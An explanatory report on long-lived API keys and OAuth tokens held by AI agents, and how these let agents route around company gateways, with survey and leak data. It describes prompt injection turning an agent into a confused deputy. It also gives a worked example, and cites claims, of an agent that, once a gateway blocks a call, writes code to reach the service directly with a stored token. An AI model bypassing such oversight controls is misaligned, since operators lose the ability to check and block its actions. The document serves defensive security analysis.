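# Standing Credentials for AI Agents: OAuth Tokens, API Keys and the Bypassing of Network Gateways

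## What are API keys, OAuth tokens and gateways, and what makes a credential "standing"?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It might search a mailbox, open a support ticket or change a file in cloud storage. Most of these actions happen on services that belong to somebody else, which require proof that the caller is allowed to act. That proof is a credential, a piece of data such as an API key or an OAuth token that the agent's program sends with its request.

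Many organisations that run agents also run a gateway, a server meant to sit in the path of the agent's calls so that someone can check, log or block them. But a service will usually accept a valid credential whatever route the request took, so an agent that holds one can often bypass the gateway and call the service directly. How serious this is depends on how long the credential lasts, what it permits and who can use it.

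### One message, two ways to prove the right to send it

An agent might need to post "The nightly build failed" in a team's chat channel. The chat service has an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can send it over the network. To use the command for posting messages, the agent's program sends a request containing the channel, the text and a credential.

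Suppose first that the service uses API keys. An administrator generates a key on a settings page and copies it into the agent's configuration. IBM's *What is an API key?* describes the key as a randomly generated string that the application sends with every request until someone refreshes or deletes it. Most keys are static and stay valid until revoked, according to Akamai, a web security company. When the message arrives, the service looks up the key, applies its permissions and usage limits, and accepts or rejects the request. A key usually identifies an application or a project, not a person, according to Lin's *What Is an API Key?* (2025). The chat service's log will therefore show that the message came with the build bot's key, but not which employee (if any) wanted it posted.

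OAuth was created to replace the practice of giving an application your password so that it could act on your account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this practice caused. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and got far more access than it needed. The user could not cut off one application without cutting off the others, and a break-in at any of them exposed the password and everything it protected. In Hardt's example of how OAuth works, a woman wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She signs in at an authorization server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service its own credential, so the service never handles her password.

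The current revision, by Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, is still a draft, but the basic sequence has survived. For the chat message it goes like this:

1. The agent's application sends the user's browser to the chat service's authorization server, with a list of the actions it wants to perform.
2. The user signs in there and approves the request.
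3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the application with a temporary code.
4. The application exchanges the code for an access token, the credential it will send with each request.
5. The application sends the message together with the access token, and the chat service validates the token and posts the message.

Slack's *chat.postMessage method* lists the errors that the posting command can return, which gives a fair picture of what a real service checks when it validates a request. The request fails if the token is invalid, has expired, or belongs to a deleted user or a removed app. It also fails if the token lacks permission to write messages, if the app is not a member of the private channel, if the channel is read-only, or if the app posts too fast (the limit is roughly one message per second per channel). Slack can also reject a request from a disallowed network address,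 which is the closest the list comes to a check on the request's route. None of the listed errors covers a message that the user never wanted, or one that skipped the gateway at the user's company.

A service could run most of these checks on an API key too, but OAuth changes when the main decision happens. Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorization server evaluates its policies when it creates an access token, and the service that receives the token can then simply validate it. The service doesn't have to make a policy decision on every call, but the approval behind a call can be as old as the token. Slack's channel checks reduce this problem slightly because they apply at the time of posting.

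### Lifetime, permission and possession

How soon a credential expires, how much it permits, and whether it works for anyone who holds it are three separate properties. People often call a credential "safe" because it expires soon or because it permits little.

An OAuth token's scope is the list of actions it permits. A token that Google issues for its Calendar API does not give access to the Contacts API. OAuth itself defines no scope values, so how narrowly a user can limit access depends on each service. Slack's basic writing scope, chat:write, lets an app post messages, but the app needs an additional scope to post in public channels it has not joined. Slack's documentation page for chat:write lists no narrower version that would allow only messages about builds, so a build bot with this scope can post any text in the channels open to it.

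A credential lasts until it expires automatically or someone revokes it, but revocation does not always take effect immediately. Some services check each token with the authorization server, so a revoked token can stop working at once. Others only verify the signature on a token that carries its own permissions and expiry date, so a revoked token may keep working until that date. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* gives this delay as a reason to keep tokens at one hour. With eight-hour tokens, the ministry could not end a compromised session until the eight hours were up.

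Credentials also differ in whether their holder must prove possession of a cryptographic key. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion document on bearer tokens with the same main title, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in the same ways, without such proof. Lin notes that API keys are bearer credentials too. A sender-constrained token works only with a proof from a private key that its rightful holder keeps. The OAuth 2.1 draft recommends sender-constrained tokens but does not require them.

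None of the three properties implies another. A bearer token that expires in five minutes may still let its holder delete every file in an account, which a program can easily do in that time. A key that lasts ten years may let its holder only read a public timetable.

### How an hourly token becomes a standing credential

A standing credential stays valid between tasks. The build bot's API key, for example, works just as well at three in the afternoon, when no build is running, as it does at midnight. A credential that the agent receives for one task and that expires when the task ends is not standing.

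OAuth can also give an application standing access, even though its access tokens expire. The OAuth 2.1 draft describes access tokens as short-lived to limit the damage from a leak, and the sample response in Jones and Hardt contains one that lasts 3,600 seconds. The same response also contains a refresh token, which is used only to obtain new access tokens. When the hour is up, the application sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token, often with a new refresh token, without anyone having to sign in or approve anything. Hardt and colleagues let the authorization server decide how long the refresh token lasts, and mention as one possibility an expiry date that keeps moving forward as long as the application uses the token at least once every seven days.

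The refresh token's lifetime is therefore the useful thing to know about an OAuth grant, and it varies a lot between providers. WorkOS's *Refresh token behavior across fourteen providers* (2026) lists these lifetimes. WorkOS sells a product that stores and renews such tokens, so it has an interest in showing that the task is awkward, but the lifetimes come from the providers' own documentation. The row for Slack without rotation comes from Slack's *Using token rotation*.

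| Service | Access token lasts | Refresh token lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Asana | 1 hour | As long as the user's authorization stands |
| Box | 60 minutes | 60 days; each use brings a new one |
| GitHub App (expiring tokens) | 8 hours | 6 months; each use brings a new one |
| Atlassian | Stated in each response | 90 days, restarting at each use |
| Google | Stated in each response | No fixed expiry; lapses after six months without use |
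| Slack, rotation on | 12 hours | Single use; each use brings a new one |
| Slack, rotation off | Never expires | None needed |

An agent that runs once a month to write a report would keep its access to Asana, Box, GitHub, Atlassian and Google indefinitely, unless the token is revoked or otherwise invalidated. The grant remains valid during the weeks it goes unused between reports, which makes it a standing credential even though every access token the agent sends is only hours old. With rotation off, a Slack access token lasts as long as an API key and needs no renewal.

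A grant may also last longer than its owner expects. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default in most cases, and the application receives a replacement each time it uses one. When a user changes the account password, Microsoft does not revoke refresh tokens held by confidential clients, which are applications with their own credentials at the authorization server. Changing a password may therefore leave some agents connected. The tokens do stop working if the user or an administrator explicitly revokes them.

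A refresh token is not always a pure bearer credential, because some authorization servers, including Slack's, also require the application's own secret. A thief who copied only a Slack refresh token could not use it to renew access. But the application needs both the token and the secret to renew its access, so a thief who takes over the machine where it keeps them gets both.

There is a good reason to let credentials persist. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for digital identity), South (2025) points out that a long task may still be running when its original access token expires. If the task runs at night, the user is asleep and cannot approve it again.

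### The Model Context Protocol

Agents can call a service's API directly, but many now go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. The host is the AI application that the user works with. It contains an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers. Each server offers tools, such as "post a message", that the model can select. The host starts a local server as a process on the user's machine. A remote server runs elsewhere and takes requests over the web, so it needs the same protections as any other web service.

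Sending the chat message through a remote MCP server can require two credentials. The client uses one to prove its right to use the server, and the server uses the other to prove its right to post in the chat service. Servers often don't require the client's credential. Of the 7,973 live remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found through security search engines, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% relied on static tokens or API keys. Most of the open servers that the team sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a customer database with more than 5,000 records, left open by mistake.

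### What a gateway handles

*Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a gateway as a component that sits on a border within an infrastructure and is "typically the only way for traffic to cross" it. But it also notes that programs inside an organisation often call its internal APIs directly, without going through a gateway.

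The word "gateway" covers several products that sit in different places and overlap little. An API gateway stands in front of the APIs that an organisation offers to others. It matches each request to the right command, applies policies such as authentication and rate limits, and passes the request on. In the chat message example, any API gateway would belong to the chat company and protect it.

The agent's owner, at the other end of the connection, might have a corporate web proxy between the company's machines and the internet. The proxy can block the chat service. It can also identify the destination of the traffic, but it cannot read the message or the token unless the company has set it up to decrypt traffic.

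A model gateway sits between the agent and the language model's provider. It carries the prompt and the model's reply, including a reply that proposes posting to the channel. But the agent's program normally posts by sending a separate request to the chat service, and that request does not pass through the model gateway.

An MCP gateway sits between MCP clients and MCP servers. It receives the name of the tool and the arguments the model has supplied for each call, so it can allow "read channel" and refuse "post message". It offers the finest control of the four for this purpose, but only over calls that the agent makes through MCP.

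### Why agents are a harder case than scripts

Companies have given credentials to scripts for decades. If a script posts one sentence whenever a build fails, a colleague can read the code and know more or less every request it will make with its key. The key may permit many other requests, but the script won't make them.

With an agent, the model chooses the calls at run time. South also stresses that a button click is a clear, auditable sign of what the user wants, whereas an agent may have to work out its task from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) add in *AI Identity* that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so checking a credential can establish which agent is calling but not how it will behave. Agents also act quickly. Even at Slack's limit of about one message a second, an agent with an hour-long token could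 send some 3,600 messages to a single channel.

The two papers disagree about how much of this is new. Otsuka and colleagues want identity systems for agents to be designed from first principles. South treats an agent that calls a service as a client application like any other, and thinks existing OAuth practice works well inside a single organisation with the user present, but less well beyond that. South seems right at least about what a service checks, since Slack runs the same checks on a message from an agent as on one from a script. But a service can infer less about a request from a valid credential when an agent is using it. For example, one Slack scope lets an app post under a user's name and picture, and Slack's documentation tells developers to use it only with that user's permission and in response to something the user did. A developer can write a script that obeys this rule,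 but it is harder to promise that a model will.

The model also reads text from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. In prompt injection, text an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. For example, the chat agent might also summarise customer emails, and one email might tell it to post the customer list in a channel that outside contractors can read. If the model complies, Slack will post the message, because the token is valid, its scope allows posting and the app belongs to the channel.

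The agent has become a confused deputy, a program with legitimate access that is induced to use it for someone without access. This can happen without a language model. An MCP server that uses one powerful chat token for every employee who connects can post into a private channel for someone who has no right to be there, because nobody programmed it to check who was asking. Prompt injection also lets someone with no credential cause the problem by writing ordinary text.

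## How do AI agents come to hold so many credentials?

The build bot in the chat example needed one credential for one service. An agent with more varied work needs several, and it can get them in at least seven ways. These differ in who issued the credential, who knows that the agent has it, and what makes it stop working.

### Keys that people give to the agent

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when the program starts. Developers often keep API keys in these variables to avoid writing them into the code, and many load them from a text file called .env in the project's folder. The service issues the key to the developer, usually for an ordinary program that predates the agent, and the key works until someone revokes it. When the developer starts a coding agent from a terminal where these variables are set, the agent gets them too and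 normally passes them on to any program it starts. The developer may not think of this as giving the agent anything, and the service can't detect it.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes tying agents' credentials to hardware, calls keys in this position "ambient bearer secrets" because any code running alongside the agent can read them and they work from anywhere. An agent may also find credentials by searching the machine. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, so it read all the machine's variables and exposed live passwords.

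People also paste keys into prompts, for instance when an agent can't log in. Again, the service issued the key to a person, but that person may now be the only one who knows the agent has it. Deleting the conversation does not revoke the key. In *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a survey by Okta, which sells identity software, 16% of respondents said they share login credentials and passwords with AI tools. The question also covered chatbots and writing assistants, so the share who have given a password to an agent is probably lower.

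The third place is the settings file of an MCP host. This file lists the servers the host should connect to and often contains a key for each. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) partly attributes leaks of these keys to the setup guides for popular MCP servers. Some guides show users how to put the key in the command that starts the server, or in the same file that developers then upload with their code. Examples for the PostgreSQL database include a full connection string, with username and password. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) still worked when it found them.

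The developer who wrote the settings file knows about these keys, at least at first, but so does anyone who gets a copy of the file. Removing a server from the list leaves its key valid. This route is common because many servers expect a static key. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers in which 53% did.

### Access that the agent borrows

When an employee clicks "allow" on an OAuth consent screen, the service issues tokens to the company that runs the AI tool, and that company stores them. The employee may well forget the grant, but an administrator who checks the service's list of connected applications can often find it. The grant lasts as long as its refresh token, which can remain valid indefinitely.

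Nudge Security, which sells tools for finding AI integrations, measured them in its customers' systems. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 74% of these organisations had at least one integration with Anthropic and 67% had one with OpenAI. Most of the integrations were OAuth grants, which often stayed active after the employee stopped using the tool. Employees also build agents inside project trackers and customer databases, and these agents often run on their creator's OAuth grant or API key. The median organisation with any agents had seven. An agent may keep its access when its creator moves to another job in the company, so an agent built by a former sales manager might still be reading the sales pipeline.

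A service account is an account that belongs to a program. An administrator creates it, and several programs often end up sharing it because connecting another program to an existing account is easier than requesting a new one. The team may know that the account exists without knowing which programs use it. The account usually stays open until an administrator closes it, and nobody wants to do that before finding everything that would break.

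Better organisation doesn't seem to stop agents from sharing credentials with other programs. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which sells software for building APIs. Three in ten said their agents call APIs with the ordinary credentials that other programs use. The figure was 43.2% among companies that design their APIs before the software around them and 23.0% among those that never do, even though the first group was more likely to keep an inventory of agents and give each one its own identity. The first group also runs many more agents, which probably explains much of the difference.

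An agent that works in a person's web browser may need no new credential. After the person signs in, a website typically gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request. The cookie usually works as a bearer credential. The agent uses the same session, so its requests carry a credential issued to the person and appear to come from the person. The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026), which presents work by the security company Token, describes how browser agents inherit the user's privileges and make it hard to tell which of the two is acting. The session ends when it expires or the user signs out, so it may not last as long as an API key. But it has no equivalent of an OAuth scope to limit the agent, so the agent can delete a project if the user can.

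### Keys that the agent finds

An agent that can read a folder can read any keys in it, such as those in an old script or a colleague's notes. A service issued each key to somebody, perhaps years ago, but no one decided that the agent should have it, and everyone may have forgotten that it exists.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that operate computers, includes a task in which an agent must finish a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab, a code-hosting service. The testers had planted fake credentials among the project's files. At step 36, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 printed the project's .env file, noted that it contained credentials and called them "not relevant". The agent got a full score on the visible task but uploaded a file that still contained an API key.

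Data collected by malware gives a rough idea of how many keys real machines hold. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, criminals tampered with JavaScript packages so that any machine that installed one searched itself for secrets. GitGuardian analysed what the malware collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets. At least 3,760 were still valid, and each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The full report puts the share of machines with more than ten secrets at about 30%. But the distribution in its web summary, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), puts that share at 44% and the share with more than twenty at roughly 30%. Most of the machines (59%) were servers that build and test software automatically, so the figures don't describe a typical laptop.

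Except for browser sessions and the OAuth grants that lapse when unused, credentials from all these routes generally stay valid until someone revokes them. Few organisations have arranged for anyone to revoke them. In Postman's survey, only 9% had a process for retiring agents, and fewer than a quarter kept a list of the agents they run. Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that more than 16% of organisations don't track the creation of new AI-related identities. The Alliance is a non-profit industry body, and Oasis Security commissioned its survey.

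### One developer, two agents, six services

Suppose a developer runs two agents on her laptop. One writes code, and the other sorts bug reports every night. Both use the same six services, and each agent has its own credentials. The database, the web search service and the error monitor take API keys. The code host, the chat service and the document store use OAuth, with an access token and a refresh token for each grant. (The keys that pay for the language models are extra.)

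Each agent therefore has three API keys, three access tokens and three refresh tokens, so the two agents hold 18 credentials. Twelve of these, the six API keys and the six refresh tokens, are standing credentials.

Each credential may be stored in more than one place. An API key might be in the .env file, the MCP settings and a laptop backup, while an OAuth token might be only in the agent's token store. In that case, the six keys and twelve tokens would exist as 30 copies, 18 of the keys and 12 of the tokens. If each key were stored in eight places, like the working secrets in the Shai-Hulud data, the total would be 60.

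If n agents each use k services with API keys and o services with OAuth, they hold n(k + 2o) credentials, of which n(k + o) are standing. With three copies of each API key and one of each OAuth token, there are n(3k + 2o) copies in total.

| Set-up | Credentials | Standing | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, six services | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| A third agent joins | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| Two agents, plus a seventh service with an API key | 20 | 14 | 36 |
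| Two agents, plus a seventh service with OAuth | 22 | 14 | 34 |
| Four agents, twelve services (half with keys, half with OAuth) | 72 | 48 | 120 |

Each agent needs its own credentials for every service, so doubling the number of both agents and services quadruples the total. Through ordinary use, ten developers with the original set-up would hold 180 credentials, 120 of them standing.

The developer could cut the total to 15 credentials by giving both agents the same three API keys. But then she couldn't revoke a key for one agent without stopping the other, and the services' logs would no longer show which agent made a call. Agents can also spread copies without her doing anything. According to the notes for DevOps Paradox's *Secrets Management for AI Agents* (2026), which featured Dwayne McDaniel of GitGuardian, an agent may pass its token to every agent it starts.

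### What organisations report about themselves

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, gives the results of a Cloud Security Alliance survey from January 2026, with 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. One question was how an AI agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action:

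| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174%, so many respondents must have chosen more than one. The 43% is therefore the share of organisations that use shared accounts for at least some agents, not the share of agents that run on them. A company with one agent on a shared account and fifty on their own identities could be counted in the 43% alongside a company that uses only shared accounts. The 31% is also a share of organisations.

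Baron also asked how often organisations rotate agents' credentials, which means replacing each credential and revoking the old one. Of those asked, 33% didn't know, 9% said rarely or never, and 20% said continuously or at each use.

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked about machine credentials more broadly. Its *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 76% of organisations see growth in non-human identities (NHIs), meaning the accounts and credentials of programs. Infosecurity Magazine misreports this share of organisations as the size of the increase in its headline, *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. According to the magazine, the survey had over 500 respondents, 85% of them in the United States.

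SANS also found that 73% of organisations deploy "agentic AI or automations that require credentials" (press accounts say 74%). A company whose only automation is a nightly backup script could presumably answer yes, so the figure is an upper limit on how many run agents with credentials.

According to the *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026), 59% of organisations rotate fewer than half of their machine credentials every 90 days. That is a poor result, though an understandable one, because SANS says teams fear that changing a credential will break whatever depends on it. The 59% figure is safer to use than the finding that 92% fail to rotate the majority, which appears to include everyone except the 8% who rotate more than three quarters. Infosecurity Magazine adds that 15% don't know their rate. If these groups don't overlap, the remaining 18% or so rotate between half and three quarters,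 which is a majority. SANS also had sponsors, but Greene says they had no part in the design or the analysis.

### What GitGuardian counted

GitGuardian scans public commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project's files, on GitHub. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new secrets in them, 34% more than in 2024. But public commits grew faster, by 42.7% to 1.94 billion, so the number of new secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

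The growth figure also depends on the method. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) records that GitGuardian first reported 23.77 million secrets for 2024, which would make the increase only about 20%. GitGuardian has since rescanned its data back to 2021 with a better filter for false alarms, and the 34% growth figure implies a revised 2024 total of about 21.4 million. The rescan makes the comparison between years fairer, but it also supports the paper's warning that this is a vendor's measurement and not a census, since the total changes with what the detectors recognise and how the vendor removes duplicates.

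GitGuardian attributes 1,275,105 of the secrets to AI services, an increase of 81%. Some of that increase may come from better labelling, because the company added many detectors for AI services in 2025 and says they identify secrets it might previously have filed as generic. The figure covers keys for AI services, such as those a developer uses to access a paid language model, rather than all the keys that agents hold. If an agent's database password leaked, it would count under databases.

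In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64% still worked. That figure excludes secrets that were already invalid in 2022 and those GitGuardian couldn't test, a qualification that one of the headings in its report omits. Some of the secrets that still work may be harmless, since GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets have little impact, but a key that still works after four years in public view is a standing credential.

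### Do AI-assisted commits leak twice as often?

GitGuardian's claim concerns one tool, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code can add a line to a commit naming itself as co-author, and GitGuardian used that line to identify commits the tool had helped write. In 2025, 3.2% of these commits leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

The doubling describes the year as a whole and had disappeared by the end of it. The rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by humans alone. By December it had fallen to 13, about the same as the human rate. (An average for the year can't be higher than the highest month, so GitGuardian must have calculated the 3.2% and the monthly rates differently.)

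From April onward, Claude Code's commits also averaged about twice as many lines. A commit with twice as much code has roughly twice as many chances to contain a key, so size alone could account for the difference. It is less clear whether size explains the later fall, because GitGuardian states in one place that the size gap had closed by the end of the year and in another that the assisted commits were still larger. The company links the fall to the release of a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September.

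The kind of project could also explain part of the gap. Someone building a new application with an agent may connect a database, a payment service and a search service in the first few commits, and each needs a key. The baseline covers all public commits, including many that need no keys, such as documentation fixes in old projects. Comparing the same developers in the same projects, with and without the agent, would be fairer, but GitGuardian's comparison does not adjust for project or developer.

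Agents could still plausibly cause leaks by copying insecure code. McDaniel points out on DevOps Paradox that coding assistants follow the templates and patterns they find, and many templates put the key directly in the code. Assistants didn't start this practice, but they can spread it quickly. The 2025 data can't separate this effect from the others.

### What public repositories leave out

Companies do much of their work in private repositories, which appear to contain secrets more often than public ones. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it examined, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It needs the owners' permission to scan internal repositories, so the sample presumably consists of its customers. They may be more careful than average, or they may have bought the product because they had a problem.

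Many secrets are found outside code. GitGuardian traced 28% of the incidents it recorded inside organisations to places such as chat channels, support tickets and shared documents. Only 4% of incidents involved both code and one of these places, so a company that scans only its code would miss most of the incidents in them.

Scanners also miss some credentials in agents' own files. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. A skill may contain a password in an ordinary English sentence, or print a key on the screen, which adds it to the text the model reads. Existing scanners look for strings in program code and don't cover these cases.

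A scan of public code also counts only leaked secrets. A company that held ten thousand keys and leaked none would not appear in GitGuardian's figures. Three of the seven routes rarely leave a trace in a repository: a key pasted into a prompt stays in the chat history, an OAuth grant usually sits on the AI vendor's servers, and a signed-in session stays in the browser. Nudge Security can detect some of the OAuth grants, but only in organisations that have installed its product.

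## How does holding a credential let an agent go around a gateway?

A company can set up a gateway and tell every team to send its agents' calls through it. But the credentials already on the developers' machines still work without the gateway.

### Three conditions for a direct call

A call that skips the gateway succeeds if and only if the agent has a network route to the service, the agent holds a credential that the service accepts, and the service accepts the call whether or not it came through the gateway.

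Suppose the company sends the chat agent's MCP traffic through a gateway that allows "read channel" and blocks "post message". Months earlier, a developer put a Slack token with permission to post in the agent's .env file. When the gateway blocks the agent's attempt to post, the agent writes a few lines of code that use the token to send the message straight to Slack. Slack accepts the token and posts the message, while the gateway's log shows only the blocked call.

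| Condition | In the example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a network route to the service | The laptop can connect to Slack | A firewall lets only the gateway connect to Slack |
| The agent holds a credential the service accepts | The token is in the .env file | Only the gateway has a token |
| The service accepts the call whichever way it came | Slack accepts the token from any network address | Slack accepts the token only from the gateway's address |

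Changing one row is enough, but only if the change applies everywhere. If the developer deletes the token from the .env file but leaves a copy in the MCP settings, the agent still has it. An office firewall doesn't help when the developer takes the laptop home. And if the agent and the gateway share an office internet address, Slack can't use the address to tell their requests apart.

A thief who has copied the token can use it from outside the company's network, where the company's firewall can't block it. To stop the thief, the company has to revoke the token or have Slack refuse it from unknown addresses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national agencies, warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations keep them static, share them between agents or protect them poorly. The attacker can then carry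 out sensitive operations under the trusted agent's identity.

The choice of credential can route an agent's traffic around a gateway even when no one intends to avoid it. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared several agent programs and used a proxy to measure their use of language models. Two of the combinations ran on a subscription account and bypassed the proxy by connecting directly to the model's vendor, so their usage figures had to come from the programs' own reports.

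### Ordinary ways around a gateway

Lyzr's *Gateway Bypass in AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists five common causes of bypass, and in three of them nobody decided to avoid the gateway. Lyzr sells a platform for managing agents, so it has an interest in pointing out what gateways miss, but the causes are ordinary. For example, a model provider's quick-start guide shows developers how to add a key and make a call, and the provider has no reason to mention the gateway their company uses.

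Coding agents probably go around gateways most often through the command line. Many services offer a command-line tool, a program run by typing a command. The tool finds a stored credential and calls the service directly. If the company routes only MCP traffic through its gateway, this call bypasses the gateway, as does a call from a software library in a script the agent has written. In *Your MCP Gateway Can't See Most of What Your Agent Does*, Fishner describes a session in which an agent merges code with GitHub's command-line tool, requests a refund from the payment company Stripe with a one-off web request, and runs a Python script. The agent's framework treats all three as the same action, running a shell command.

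Agents have good reasons to use command-line tools. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tools need no set-up and that models have seen millions of examples of shell commands in training, whereas they have to read an MCP tool's description at run time. The paper still recommends MCP for production data, partly because an agent with a shell can read the credentials in its environment.

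An agent can go around a gateway even when the gateway hasn't refused a call. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested two agent programs that were connected to a gateway but still had their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never called the gateway.

Many gateways also depend on a setting that directs the agent's traffic to them. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* describes a gateway that works with any agent a team can point at its address. Teams can adopt it easily because they don't have to change the agent's code, but an agent configured with a different address will connect there instead. An environment variable can also direct a machine's web traffic to a proxy. Fishner, whose company sells such a proxy, admits that nothing stops an agent from clearing the variable. He argues that the agent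 gains nothing by doing so if the real keys exist only at the proxy, so his defence depends on the agent not holding them.

A local MCP server is harder to monitor because it exchanges messages with its host without using the network. If a tool only reads local files, no traffic leaves the machine. If the tool posts to Slack, the server sends an ordinary encrypted web request with its own token. A corporate web proxy might record that the machine contacted Slack, but the MCP gateway has no record of the tool call.

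An agent on an unmanaged machine, such as a contractor's laptop, may have none of the company's settings or network rules. Even if the credential is the only thing it has from the company, the agent can use it to reach the service without going through the gateway.

### OAuth grants between two cloud services

Suppose an employee connects an AI research assistant to the company's document store through OAuth. Her click on "allow" may be the last step that crosses the company's network. The vendor's servers then request documents from the store's servers, perhaps every night, and the traffic runs between the two providers' data centres. The transfers would continue even if every computer in the company's office were switched off.

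A gateway on the company's network can't inspect or block this traffic, however well it is configured. The company doesn't control the route, so it has to revoke the grant or use whatever restrictions the document store offers. Attackers used grants between cloud services in the Drift and Vercel breaches.

Tools that search for unapproved cloud services may miss the transfers too. According to Entra Diff's *Global Secure Access and Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps coexistence* (2026), Microsoft's product builds its discovery report by comparing traffic logs from firewalls, proxies and software on users' devices with a catalogue of more than 31,000 cloud applications. These logs could show that the employee visited the vendor's website, but they wouldn't contain the nightly transfers. The document store's records are a better place to look, because the store receives every request.

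A gateway can be part of this path if it keeps the tokens itself. Posta's *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* describes a design in which the user consents once in the browser and the gateway stores the resulting tokens. The agent then has to call through the gateway because it has no token of its own. This only works if the agent can connect to the company's gateway, which an AI vendor's ready-made integration may not allow.

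### The earlier problem of cloud access security brokers

Companies had a similar problem with employees when work moved to cloud services. An employee could open the service on a home computer, sign in with a password and avoid every control on the office network. Vendors responded with the cloud access security broker (CASB), software that sits between users and cloud services, monitors activity and applies the company's rules. The research firm Gartner defined the term in 2012.

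Some CASBs use a forward proxy, which receives traffic because software or settings on the employee's device send it there. ManageEngine, a vendor, acknowledges that a forward proxy set up this way can't monitor unmanaged devices. A reverse proxy can, because signing in routes the employee's traffic through it. Skyhigh Security's *Skyhigh CASB Architecture* describes how a customer sets this up by changing the cloud application's entry in the customer's identity provider, the system through which its employees sign in. An employee on a home computer still has to sign in, so her traffic still goes through the proxy.

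Other CASBs connect to the cloud service's API instead of intercepting traffic. They receive a feed of activity and respond shortly after each event. TechTarget's *Choosing between proxy vs. API CASB deployment modes* notes that these CASBs are likely to work only with particular services, because each service has its own API.

The proxies never stopped every bypass. Zscaler, another vendor, says reverse proxies frequently broke the applications behind them. Microsoft now recommends controls inside its Edge browser, which it considers much harder to circumvent than a reverse proxy.

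Agents make the problem worse because they often don't sign in. An agent with an API key never visits a sign-in page, and one with a refresh token may rely on a sign-in from months ago. Microsoft's session controls cover browser sessions, and its access controls don't support installed apps that sign in without a person present. The activity feed works better for agents because it doesn't depend on a request's route, but the agent may already have deleted the file by the time the CASB responds.

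Agents are also better than employees at finding workarounds. Most employees wouldn't know how to write a script to get around the broker when an upload fails, but a coding agent writes scripts routinely. Fishner argues that agents bypass controls exactly when those controls fail, because an agent that finds its MCP server down will look for another method. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements.

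Blocking is also less useful against a gateway bypass. A company can block a cloud service it never approved, and much of a CASB's work was finding such services. But in a bypass, as Lyzr points out, the company has usually approved both the agent and the service, and the only problem is that the agent reaches the service without going through the gateway. Blocking Slack would stop the bypass, but it would also stop everyone else from using Slack.

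### What a gateway achieves, and why teams avoid it

For agents that do use it, a gateway can block actions whatever text the model produces. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes this case most strongly, arguing that if the gateway is the only way to reach the services, an action it refuses never reaches them.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call got through. Kodathala concedes that a policy of denying a tool will obviously deny it, and sees the value in getting the same result with every model. In a separate banking test, the gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but also a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

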